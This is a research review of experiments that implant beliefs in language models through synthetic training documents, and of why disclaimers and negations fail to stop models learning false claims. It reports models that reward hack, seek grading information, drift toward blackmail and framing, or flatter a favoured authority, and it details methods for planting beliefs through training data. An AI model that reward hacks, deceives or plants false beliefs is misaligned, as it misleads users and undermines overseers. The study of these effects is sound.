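| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 31% |
| Swapped the two preferences | 33% |
| Recalled both, then gave the leadership's preference in order to please it | 18% |
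| Described only the leadership's preference | 11% |
| Recalled both, then chose the wrong style on its merits | 5% |

The correct answers and the two kinds of error in which the model recalled both preferences add up to 54%. The model therefore produced the EU's preference somewhere in its response far more often than it gave a correct final answer.

The second piece of evidence is that each copy recalled the preferences of its favoured authority best. Averaged over several pairings, the copy trained to please the grader recalled the grader's preferences 97% of the time. The copy that favoured users recalled users' preferences 94% of the time, and the copy that favoured the leadership recalled the leadership's preferences 93% of the time.

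For the third, Højmark and colleagues trained the same starting models again for the three cases with the lowest recall, leaving out the documents about the competing authority. Recall rose from 27% to 100%, from 53% to 100% and from 71% to 99%.

This last experiment shows that the documents can teach the preference, but not that the model learned it when trained on both sets, because the competing documents might have interfered. The answers that swapped the preferences look more like confusion than an attempt to please anyone. The evidence for a tendency to please is strongest in the 18% of answers where the model's reasoning gives pleasing the leadership as the motive. Low recall here probably had more than one cause.

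The rise to 99% also depends on exclusions. That model had learned to cheat on coding tasks by looking for information about how its work would be scored, and in 23 of 96 cases it responded to the question by trying to search a repository or the web. Højmark and colleagues excluded those cases, and counting them as failures would give about 75%.

### Good answers and unchanged behaviour

A model can also pass nearly every test of a belief without the belief having its expected effects. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack through reinforcement learning (training by reward) can become misaligned in unrelated ways. Earlier work found that using a prompt during this training that describes the hacking as acceptable largely prevents the wider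 misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether training the model on documents beforehand could provide the same protection.

Llama 3.3 70B was trained on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Its outputs then agreed with this view much more than the original model's did on direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. It also rated its own hacks more favourably.

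The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. If it had absorbed the view as intended, it should have learned to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. Instead, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined misalignment score that included blackmail and framing a colleague, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The prompt still prevented most of the damage.

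Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed the reassuring message. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a new association, did steer later training as intended. The model appeared to accept the documents in both cases, so the belief tests didn't predict which attempt would work.

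The claim was partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to facts like the winner of a prize. The documents had also made the model somewhat more misaligned before any reinforcement, but only on the blackmail test. The main comparison still held without that test.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also reports that training can change a model's answers without changing its behaviour. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to closely related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on practical tasks. Training on political conversations did affect behaviour on a practical task, a test of gender bias.

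This seems to conflict with the smart oven example, where an implanted claim did affect a practical task. The difference may be that code for an oven needs a temperature, which the documents supply, whereas a more negative view of the gig economy rarely determines what to do next.

The training recipe may also matter. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that their models reliably answered direct questions about the implanted preferences but often didn't use them in coding tasks. They therefore dropped the web text and document tag from Slocum and colleagues' recipe, both of which make implanted facts less prominent.

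### Sampling error and repeated training

Small tests produce uncertain scores even when the grading is perfect. If a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a 95% margin of roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 60% right, the margins look like this:

| Questions | Correct | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | ±21 points | 39–81% |
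| 50 | 30 | ±14 points | 46–74% |
| 370 | 222 | ±5 points | 55–65% |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives a margin of zero for a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, yet a model with a true rate of 86% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

Comparing two models is harder still. With 50 separate questions each and scores near 60%, the margin on the difference is about 19 points, so 60% against 75% could easily be chance. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question usually narrows the margin. Asking the same question repeatedly adds less information than the number of answers suggests. Højmark and colleagues got their 312 answers about EU law by asking 24 variations of the question 13 times each, so their results are a weaker guide to performance on new questions than answers to 312 different questions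 would be.

Two training runs with the same recipe can also produce different scores because they see different documents, or the same ones in a different order. Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b five times, drawing documents from the same pool with a new random seed each time. The models' rates of using list comprehensions ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training and from 82% to 86% at the end.

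The runs' scores differ by about as much as sampling error alone would produce with 200 to 245 usable answers per run. But any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs might have differed more.

The runs in *Shallow Beliefs* varied much more, perhaps because reinforcement learning adds randomness, but they still support the conclusion. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. If the documents made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1/126, or 0.8%.

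If s is the standard deviation between training runs, the margin for the recipe as a whole, measured on a single run, becomes

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n + s²)

Suppose s is 5 points and p is again 60%. Testing one model on 50 questions then gives a margin of about 17 points, and using 1,000 questions only reduces it to about 10. Training five models and testing each on a different set of 50 questions reduces the margin on their average score to about 7 points, with a quarter as many questions.

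## What happens when the documents say the claim is false

Labelling a document as false does little to stop a model from accepting what it claims. The most detailed evidence is in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*. Slocum and colleagues took training sets that implant a claim well, added clear signs that the claim was false, and trained models on the result. They did the same with synthetic chats between a user and an assistant.

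| Added text | Where it stood | Blatant falsehoods | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer: a synthetic document meant to make models believe something false | Top of each document | Acceptance fell | Little or no change |
| "This is a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Top of each document | Acceptance fell | Little or no change |
| Generic disclaimer plus a summary of the false account and a list of its false parts | Top of each document | Acceptance fell | Little or no change |
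| Disclaimer in a chat | Start of the user's message | Acceptance fell | No change |
| Disclaimer in a chat | Start of the assistant's reply | Acceptance fell slightly less | No change |
| Summary of the false account, with an instruction to pretend it is true | Top of each document | Not accepted | Still accepted, but less on a hard test |
| False account, with an instruction to pretend it is true | System prompt of each chat | Not accepted | Not accepted |

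The paper shows these results as bar charts without exact figures.

The generic disclaimer doesn't identify what is false. A 500-token article about the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting LIV Golf contains many true statements, and even a careful reader couldn't tell which statements to reject. The version that lists the false parts fixes this problem, but it worked no better on the plausible claims. It also has to repeat the claim to deny it, which adds one more occurrence of the claim to every document.

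A training document's opening line can affect when a model mentions a claim without making the model less likely to accept it. The tag that Slocum and colleagues normally put at the start of their documents made models bring up the implanted fact less often when the topic was unrelated, but had little effect on whether they accepted it when asked.

### Recognising the falsehood when asked

The same disclaimers work well in a prompt. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. If someone pastes in the article that begins "Notice: the article below is fabricated" and asks whether Ilse Tarrow won the Halvern Prize, the model will probably answer that the article is unreliable. After training on thousands of such articles, the same model may well answer that she won.

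Finding a disclaimer in the first line is an easy test, but the result rules out the simplest explanation, that the model can't understand the warning. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model ignores the disclaimer during training or registers it and learns the claim anyway.

When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate how artificial a sample of 40 documents looked, it rated those without disclaimers as highly synthetic on most topics, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning. The model still learned from the documents without disclaimers. However, a synthetic appearance is weaker evidence than a disclaimer that a document is false, because synthetic text can be accurate.

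Training also led the models to rate documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For two of the plausible claims, about the Kansas abortion vote and the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, the trained models rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A developer who wants to know whether a training set looks false should therefore have the model rate the documents before training on them.

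Warning models about the whole method didn't reduce their acceptance of false claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post in which Wang and colleagues describe SDF, and then trained them on the false documents. They also pasted the post into the prompts of models that had already learned a false claim. The first test alone would prove little, because a model can't always use what it has learned from documents, but the second test doesn't depend on that ability.

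### Training a model to pretend

Only one variant kept the model from accepting any class of claim. In each training chat, the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) gave the false account, labelled it false, and added "you must pretend as if these facts are true". The assistant answered as if they were. When the researchers tested the model without the system prompt, it went back to rejecting the claims.

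Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role, so training changed how it acted in that role but not its ordinary answers. The model still learned the plausible claims from chats with a plain disclaimer, so the chat format alone wasn't enough to prevent learning.

Another possible reason is that the system prompt contained the false account, so the model could copy the assistant's answers from it and had little need to learn them. This is the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found in models not told to pretend. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on the same chats with a system prompt that presents the account as true. If the model still didn't learn the claims, pretending would not be the main cause.

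The version with documents also began with a summary of the false facts, yet the model accepted the more plausible claims. This is some evidence that copying isn't the full explanation. But a summary leaves more to learn from the rest of the document, and if the training loss included the summary, the model could also have learned the claims from it.

### Negation neglect

A study that reached the press in May 2026 named this effect "negation neglect" and found it even for absurd claims. One example, described in CDR.cz's *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*, was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. A Qwen model's average belief rate for six such claims was 2.5% before training. It rose to 92.4% after training on documents that presented the claims as true, and to 88.6% after training on documents that negated them.

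*Les grands modèles de langage continuent de croire à des affirmations fausses* describes a notice above the document saying that its claims were entirely false, and other warnings attached to individual sentences. Corrections that named the real winner lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Local negation, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", lowered it sharply.

The gap between the two figures is small, and they may not be exactly comparable, because press accounts attribute the 92.4% to the Qwen model but give the 88.6% only as an average.

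This result is more extreme than the one for Llama, where disclaimers did reduce acceptance of blatant falsehoods. Perhaps a disclaimer helps only when a claim contradicts much of what the model has already learned. A win for Sheeran conflicts with the result of one race and with what people expect of singers, while an inverse cube law conflicts with much of physics. But the studies used different models and documents, so this is a guess.

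### Fiction authors and expert denials

A denial might work better if it resembled the denials in ordinary text. A researcher tested this in a small set of fine-tuning experiments and posted the results on an online forum. A bare statement that the document was false had little effect. Models accepted the claim significantly less when an opening of about the same length attributed the text to a known fiction author or said that a credible expert had called the claim false.

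The experiment used only one claim, and a commenter objected that the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim without learning to pay attention to denials. The researcher agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Any mention of athletics or medals seemed to make a significant difference, and the effect was hard to reproduce with general denials.

Other evidence gives reason for caution. According to CDR.cz, presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source didn't help suppress the claims in the larger study. The "Makebelievistan" label didn't help suppress plausible claims in Llama. And when Slocum and colleagues attributed false claims to respected people and institutions, acceptance didn't clearly rise, so it is a little surprising that an expert's denial would lower it.

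Naming an author could still have a different effect from a label such as "fiction", since the model has presumably learned a lot about well-known novelists in pretraining. The idea is worth testing on many claims, but evidence from one claim isn't enough to recommend it.

### Comparing positive and negated documents

A low belief rate after training on negated documents doesn't show that the denial worked. The model may have learned nothing from the documents at all. To tell, researchers need the same documents without the denial and a score from before training. If b is the belief rate before training, p the rate after positive documents and n the rate after negated ones, the share of the increase that the denial prevented is

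s = (p − n) / (p − b)

A denial with no effect gives s = 0, and one that keeps belief at its starting level gives s = 1. If negated documents raise belief more than positive ones do, s is negative. The averages in the negation neglect study give an s of about 0.04 for the warnings and 0.58 for the corrections.

Here is how some invented results would read:

| Before | After positive documents | After negated documents | Reading |
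|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 4% | Neither set taught the claim, so the denial had nothing to suppress |
| 3% | 90% | 87% | Both sets taught the claim, and the denial failed |
| 3% | 90% | 4% | The denial kept the model from accepting the claim |
| 50% | 90% | 15% | The model learned that the claim is false |

A score of 4% after fine-tuning on negated documents is good enough for a developer who only wants the model not to spread the claim. It doesn't show that the model learned the claim was false, because belief started at 3% and could hardly fall. A claim that the model accepts about half the time before fine-tuning makes a better test, since belief can then move in either direction.

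The recent events in the Llama experiments come close to this. Before training, the model already tended to agree with the false versions, so its acceptance of them had plenty of room to fall. If the model had learned from the disclaimers that these accounts were false, it should have accepted them less often than before. The disclaimers made little or no difference to acceptance, so the model doesn't seem to have learned this.

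### When neither set teaches much

Developers can easily mistake weak learning for a successful denial. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 fact-checks of a rumour and finds that the model still rejects it. The model may have learned nothing from the fact-checks. Training on 500 articles that spread the rumour would probably have left belief low too, as 500 positive documents did for Slocum and colleagues.

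The formula for s is useless in such cases because p − b is close to zero. Suppose belief is 7% before training, 14% after positive documents and 10% after negated ones. Then s is 57%, and the denial looks fairly effective. But with 100 separate questions for each model, the 95% margin on the difference between 14% and 10% is about 9 points. The denial could have prevented all of the learning or increased it, and another training run could easily reverse which of the two figures is higher.

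No published experiment seems to have found weak, unstable recall from both positive and negated documents about the same claim. Someone may well have run one without publishing it, since researchers have little reason to report a comparison in which the model learned little from either set. The nearest case is the attempt to teach a model that bleach is a good sports drink. It used only positive documents, and the model learned so little from them that a disclaimer would have had almost nothing to suppress.

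### Scores near the top of the scale

The opposite problem arises when positive documents push belief close to 100%. A disclaimer could then weaken what the model learned without changing the score much. To see this, suppose that a model's belief rate depends on some underlying strength x:

belief rate = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Now let a disclaimer reduce x by 2 for every claim:

| Claim | x without disclaimer | Belief rate | x with disclaimer | Belief rate |
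|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5 | 99% | 3 | 95% |
| Blatantly false | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |

The disclaimer has the same effect on x in both rows, but belief falls by 4 points for the plausible claim and by 46 for the blatant one. Something similar could partly explain why, in Llama, disclaimers appeared to matter only for blatant falsehoods.

In support of this idea, acceptance fell substantially on the choice between two full accounts when documents began with an instruction to pretend. That test is harder to pass than a direct question, so a weakened belief is more likely to show. Researchers who want to measure a disclaimer's effect should probably include a test on which models trained on positive documents score well below 100%.

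The problem can't account for negation neglect. On this scale, the positive documents raised x by about 6.2, from −3.7 to 2.5, and the warnings reduced that increase by only about 0.4, or about 7%. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over six claims.

### Controls and grading

Even a clear fall in belief doesn't show that the model understood the denial. When Slocum and colleagues included their document tag in the loss, acceptance of the false claims fell, especially on the harder tests, although the tag had no meaning. A fair comparison therefore needs a third set of documents with a neutral notice in place of the disclaimer, such as "Notice: the article below appeared in the regional edition". The notice should be about as long as the disclaimer, and training should treat both the same way.

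It also helps to ask about something the documents never mention. A model trained on the Halvern articles could be too ready to credit Ilse Tarrow with any prize. If it also answers yes when asked whether she won the equally fictitious Corvane Medal, its belief rate for the Halvern Prize overstates what it learned about that prize.

Some questions can also understate what a model learned from a denial. A model trained on "Ilse Tarrow did not win the 2019 Halvern Prize" has only one name to connect with the prize. It may give that name when asked who won, even if it would correctly answer no when asked whether she won. Corrections avoid this problem because they name the real winner, which may be part of why they worked better than warnings. Researchers should therefore ask both kinds of question and report the scores separately.

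Finally, leaving out ambiguous answers, as Slocum and colleagues did on open questions, can hide the effect of a disclaimer. Suppose 100 answers from each of two models came out like this:

| Training documents | Treat the claim as true | Treat it as false | Ambiguous | Belief rate without ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 5 | 15 | 94% |
| Negated | 30 | 3 | 67 | 91% |

The disclaimer changed the model's behaviour, even though the almost identical belief rates suggest that it failed. The model trained on negated documents stated the claim far less often. It was usually noncommittal, although the disclaimer called for it to reject the claim firmly.

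## Why the denial does not attach to the claim

In a document with a disclaimer, the text after the disclaimer still states the claim, so a model lowers its loss by learning to predict it. It is harder to explain why the model doesn't also learn that the claim belongs only in documents that open with a warning. The four main candidate explanations are that the loss doesn't favour learning this, that models process negation badly, that they haven't learned to discount text that carries a warning, and that nothing in the training set contradicts the claim.

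### Two lessons with the same loss

Take the sentence "The architect Ilse Tarrow won the 2019 Halvern Prize" and consider only the word "Halvern". Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.01 before training and 0.9 afterwards. The penalty then falls from −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to −ln 0.9 = 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Several different lessons would bring it down that far:

| What the model learns | Probability after the disclaimer | Probability without it | Training penalty |
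|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Tarrow won | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Articles with this warning say that Tarrow won | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tarrow didn't win, though articles with this warning say so | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Every training document begins with the disclaimer, so the probabilities in the third column never enter the loss. But the belief rate depends on those probabilities, because the probe questions come without the disclaimer.

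A toy model shows how training on a claim with a disclaimer might also raise the claim's probability without one. Suppose the language model gives the claim a score z = a + b·s and a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here s is how strongly the disclaimer registers in the language model's activations when it reaches the claim, and s is zero without a disclaimer. Training starts with b = 0 and changes a and b in proportion to their effect on z, which is 1 for a and s for b. The change in a then accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the rise in z, and that part carries over to text without a disclaimer.

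| Strength of the disclaimer, s | Probability after the disclaimer | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

A notice in the first line may have only a faint effect on what the model computes 300 tokens later, whereas an instruction to pretend could affect nearly everything it computes in a chat. That would fit the result for the one variant that kept Llama from accepting any class of claim. But a real network is far more complicated than two numbers, and nobody has measured s, so this part is conjecture and only the tie in the loss is certain.

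Research on emergent misalignment gives some indirect evidence that models tend to learn the broader of two lessons that fit their training data. In emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, misbehave in many areas. The ICLR paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. In an earlier post on this work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the researchers got the narrow version by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice without misbehaving on general questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the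 learning schedule instead. They found no strong run that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss.

The analogy is not strong evidence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but this quick recovery disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses. A subject like medicine is also a different kind of condition from a warning at the top of a page.

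### When the denial is among the predicted words

Local negation changes the words that the model has to predict around the claim. In "The architect Ilse Tarrow did not win the 2019 Halvern Prize", the word after the name is "did" instead of "won". The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so training that raises one of them lowers the others:

| Next word after "The architect Ilse Tarrow" | Before training | After documents with a disclaimer | After documents with local negation |
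|---|---|---|---|
| won | 0.02 | 0.9 | at most 0.1 |
| did | 0.01 | at most 0.1 | 0.9 |

With local negation, the denial appears where the claim would have been, so a model cannot reach the same loss while still giving "won" a high probability after that opening.

The model usually has to predict the words of a disclaimer too, unless the researchers exclude them from the loss. But those words come at the start of the document, before any mention of Tarrow. The model learns from them how such articles open, which helps little in answering a question about a prize. A warning placed after the claim would teach the model that a denial follows it. But the model would still learn to state the claim first, and a short answer might end before the denial.

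Local negation doesn't remove every trace of the claim. Once "did not win the 2019" is in the context, the loss still favours "Halvern" as the next word, so the model may come to associate the architect with the prize. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) report a small test of this in a footnote to *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on definitions that linked meaningless aliases to famous people by "is" or "is not". When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model was more likely to name the person in the definition if the definition used "is". But "is" had no such advantage when they asked about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived. Either the model had also linked aliases to the person's attributes after "is not" definitions, or neither kind of definition had taught it much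 about attributes.

The ordinary loss has no term that directly lowers the probability of a denied word. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) added such a term, called an unlikelihood objective, when training the older model BERT on negated sentences. In its usual form, the penalty for giving a denied word a probability of p is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 nats at a probability of 0.9 and almost zero at 0.01. With this addition, BERT's top answer was wrong on only 4% of a set of negated factual statements.

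Such a term may not be necessary. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes fill-in-the-blank models that often complete "A robin is not a" with "bird". After further training on negated sentences with the usual objective, such models were much less likely to predict the negated word. In both cases, the test sentence itself contained the "not". The models got better at processing a negation in their input, which is different from recalling later that a particular claim was false.

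### How well models process "not"

Perhaps models handle negation so badly that the denial hardly affects what they compute. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. For example, one completion described an animal that cannot fly as a bird.

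The same models were far from blind to the negation. Adding "not" shifted their relative preference towards the correct answer in 95–98% of pairs, even though the shift was often too small to change which answer came first. Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

1. In the early layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) carries the "not" to the word it negates.
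2. In the middle layers, the model builds a representation of the negated phrase as a whole. For "not a gas", for example, it promotes words like "solid".
3. The model also suppresses words related to the original phrase, but more weakly.
4. Later attention layers promote words that commonly go with the original phrase, such as "frog" for an amphibian, and these often win.

Switching off the late attention layers raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. This is good evidence that the late layers reduce accuracy on these prompts, although about a third of the answers were still wrong. The researchers chose the starting layer that scored highest, so these are the best results the method could give.

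Current commercial models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, including Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The questions are strange enough that a model might reasonably treat the negation as a typing error, although the researchers screened them for grammar and ambiguity.

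Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found one attention head that helps retrieve this answer by attending to words like "Spain". When the model handled the negation correctly, the head's attention to those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it failed, attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%, so the suppression still occurred but was too weak to overcome a well-supported answer.

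Training on negated questions can also teach something other than negation. After Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on such questions with ordinary SFT, it changed its answer 96.8% of the time on the type of question it had trained on, up from 58.1%. But it relied on a few stock alternatives. When the answer it should have avoided was the alternative it gave most often, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training. With an unlikelihood term added, the model almost always avoided the original answer, but only 54% of its new answers were of the right type, such as a city.

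After training, models believe a claim less often if the documents used local negation, which depends on the word "not", than if they carried a notice containing "fabricated" and "false". If poor processing of "not" were the cause, the opposite would happen. Models also easily recognise the disclaimers when asked about the documents, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

Understanding the disclaimer perfectly wouldn't stop the model from learning the claim. Suppose the model represents the Halvern article as entirely false while processing it. The next word is still "Halvern", the model still gave that word a low probability, and training still changes the weights to raise it. How the model represents the disclaimer affects which weights change, but it doesn't cancel the update.

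Training can also weaken a model's internal response to falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train models to believe facts placed inside a special tag in the prompt. They translated the models' activations into words and counted those related to falsity. The original model scored 1.46 for tagged false statements, not far below its 1.74 for untagged ones. After training, the signal was weaker for false statements in general and almost absent for tagged ones. The trained models maintained the false fact in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. Because these models were trained specifically to accept tagged facts, the results don't show that training on negated documents has the same effect, but they suggest that a model which recognises a warning at the start of training may respond to it less by the end.

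### Learning to discount labelled text

Models can learn to treat marked text differently, if their training gives them a reason to. The main experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows this most clearly. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

1. The first stage contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. After the first string, the definition always agreed with the answers. After the second, it never did: if a definition made abc Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else.
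2. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each string.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It used definitions more when they carried the string that had been reliable in the first stage. Since both strings were random, the model could have learned the difference only from how well each had predicted the answers. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs.

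The training losses for the two kinds of definition were nearly identical throughout. The model predicted both equally well but relied more on one when it answered questions. So a low loss on a document doesn't determine how far the model will treat its content as true, which is consistent with the tie in the Halvern example.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes how learning a definition affects the answers. A small training step on a definition changes the loss on a question by about

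−η · (g_definition · g_question)

where η is the step size and each g is the gradient of the corresponding loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. After the first stage, they did point in more similar directions for definitions with the reliable string, even for aliases on which the model hadn't yet trained. It's still unclear why. The researchers suspected a known side effect of training in small batches, and the preference did fade with larger batches, but so did performance in general.

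The model probably doesn't retrieve the source when it answers. In the main experiment, a linear probe on the model's activations during a question could not identify which string had introduced the alias. If disclaimers work the same way, a model wouldn't retrieve an article's warning when answering a question, so the warning would have to have its effect while the model was being trained on the article.

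*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment with more natural sources. GPT-3 trained on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, with "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" giving a different description of each. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also contained examples of behaviour that matched one source or the other. The researchers then asked what the remaining 20 chatbots do:

| How often the examples matched TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
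|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

This effect is much larger than the one in Pythia, perhaps because the task was easier. Every chatbot had two competing descriptions, so the model had to choose between two learned answers instead of rejecting the only one. It also only had to recall the description, and early attempts to make it behave as the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

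The negated documents had nothing like the questions in Pythia's first stage. Treating the labelled articles as false did not help the model predict any later text, so training on them gave it no practice in doing so. This may also be why well-known names and institutions made no clear difference to whether Llama accepted the claims. Pretraining could have taught some distrust of text marked as fake, which may explain why acceptance fell for blatant falsehoods, but nobody has traced that fall to pretraining.

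There are several reasons not to expect too much from learned distrust. In the first stage of training, Pythia partly absorbed even the unreliable definitions, although the answers contradicted them. The preference also disappeared when the person's name came before the alias in a definition, much as in the reversal curse. Definitions marked with a third string, which the model had never seen, led to better answers about who an alias referred to than definitions marked with the trusted string. The researchers couldn't explain this last result, and they used only artificial data.

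### Nothing to contradict the claim

A training set made up of negated documents about one claim contains no text in which that claim fails. Contradicting text would break the tie in the loss. Suppose that 10% of the articles carry no disclaimer and name the real winner, the invented Pavel Ostrin, where the other 90% name Ilse Tarrow. A model that ignores the disclaimer can do no better than to give Tarrow 0.9 and Ostrin 0.1 everywhere. Treating each name as one token, its average penalty is

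−(0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats

A model that uses the disclaimer can assign each name a probability of 0.9 in the right kind of article, for a penalty of 0.105 nats. The data now favour the narrower lesson by 0.22 nats.

Models seem able to learn a condition when some of the training data depend on it, and the document tag that Slocum and colleagues used may be an example. A model that brought up the implanted fact everywhere would have predicted the untagged web pages badly, and the trained models did mention the fact more when the researchers left those pages out. But hardly any untagged page would have given the true answer to the questions at issue, so the pages did nothing to limit the models' acceptance of the false one. The results are compatible with this interpretation, but Slocum and colleagues didn't design the comparison to test it.

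A model may not learn to reject a coherent falsehood even when its training data contradict it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random but 48.8% when they all followed one false rule, so in the second case it had no preference for the truth.

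One false rule of a different kind did less well, so coherence alone doesn't determine the outcome. These models also started with no knowledge, unlike Llama, which had learned true versions of many of the claims in pretraining. Still, synthetic documents about one claim resemble the coherent case, because they all follow a single description of a false world.

Replacing the falsehood works better than surrounding it with a warning. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5 on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately. The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires:

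| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| The false posts | 15 of 36 |
| The same posts, corrected | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Across three runs, the model trained on the false posts made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the posts corrected the figure to 24 but kept the misleading wording, models still asserted the arrests. A correction apparently has to change the part of the sentence that makes the false claim.

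Contradiction may repair less when it comes after the false training. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, then had a fixed rule pick a country's capital from eight cards using only the models' yes-or-no answers. Later training on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers but not the rule's choices.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Three of the four explanations are compatible. When the right and wrong lessons give the same loss, the loss does not determine which one the model learns, but learned distrust or contradicting text could. Weak processing of negation is the competing explanation, because it would interfere with learning even if the data favoured the right lesson. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but mostly on aliases, capitals and mathematical problems rather than long documents with disclaimers.

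An experiment could use 240 invented claims, 200 for practice and 40 for the test. Every version of the model would train on the same negated documents about the 40 test claims, with one change:

| Change | How it works | Belief should fall if the cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Reading practice | The model first answers questions about labelled and unlabelled articles on the practice claims, with each article in the prompt | Weak processing of denials |
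| Trust practice | The model first trains on the same articles and the same questions, but as separate examples | No habit of discounting labelled text |
| Contradicting text | A few unlabelled articles give the true account of each test claim | Nothing to favour the narrower lesson |

The first two changes use the same text, so a difference between their results would distinguish the effect of reading a warning from the effect of learning to discount what follows it. An experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues hints at the result. When they put the definitions in the same prompt as the questions, the model used the definitions but learned no preference for either string.

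Each change needs its own control. For trust practice, a second model should train on the same material with the disclaimers assigned at random. The contradicting articles could lower belief by teaching the true answer, so another model should train on them alongside documents that have a neutral notice in place of the disclaimer. If belief falls just as far in that model, the disclaimer did not add to the drop. Every model should also train on ordinary positive documents about a few other claims, because otherwise a model that had learned to distrust every document would look like a success.

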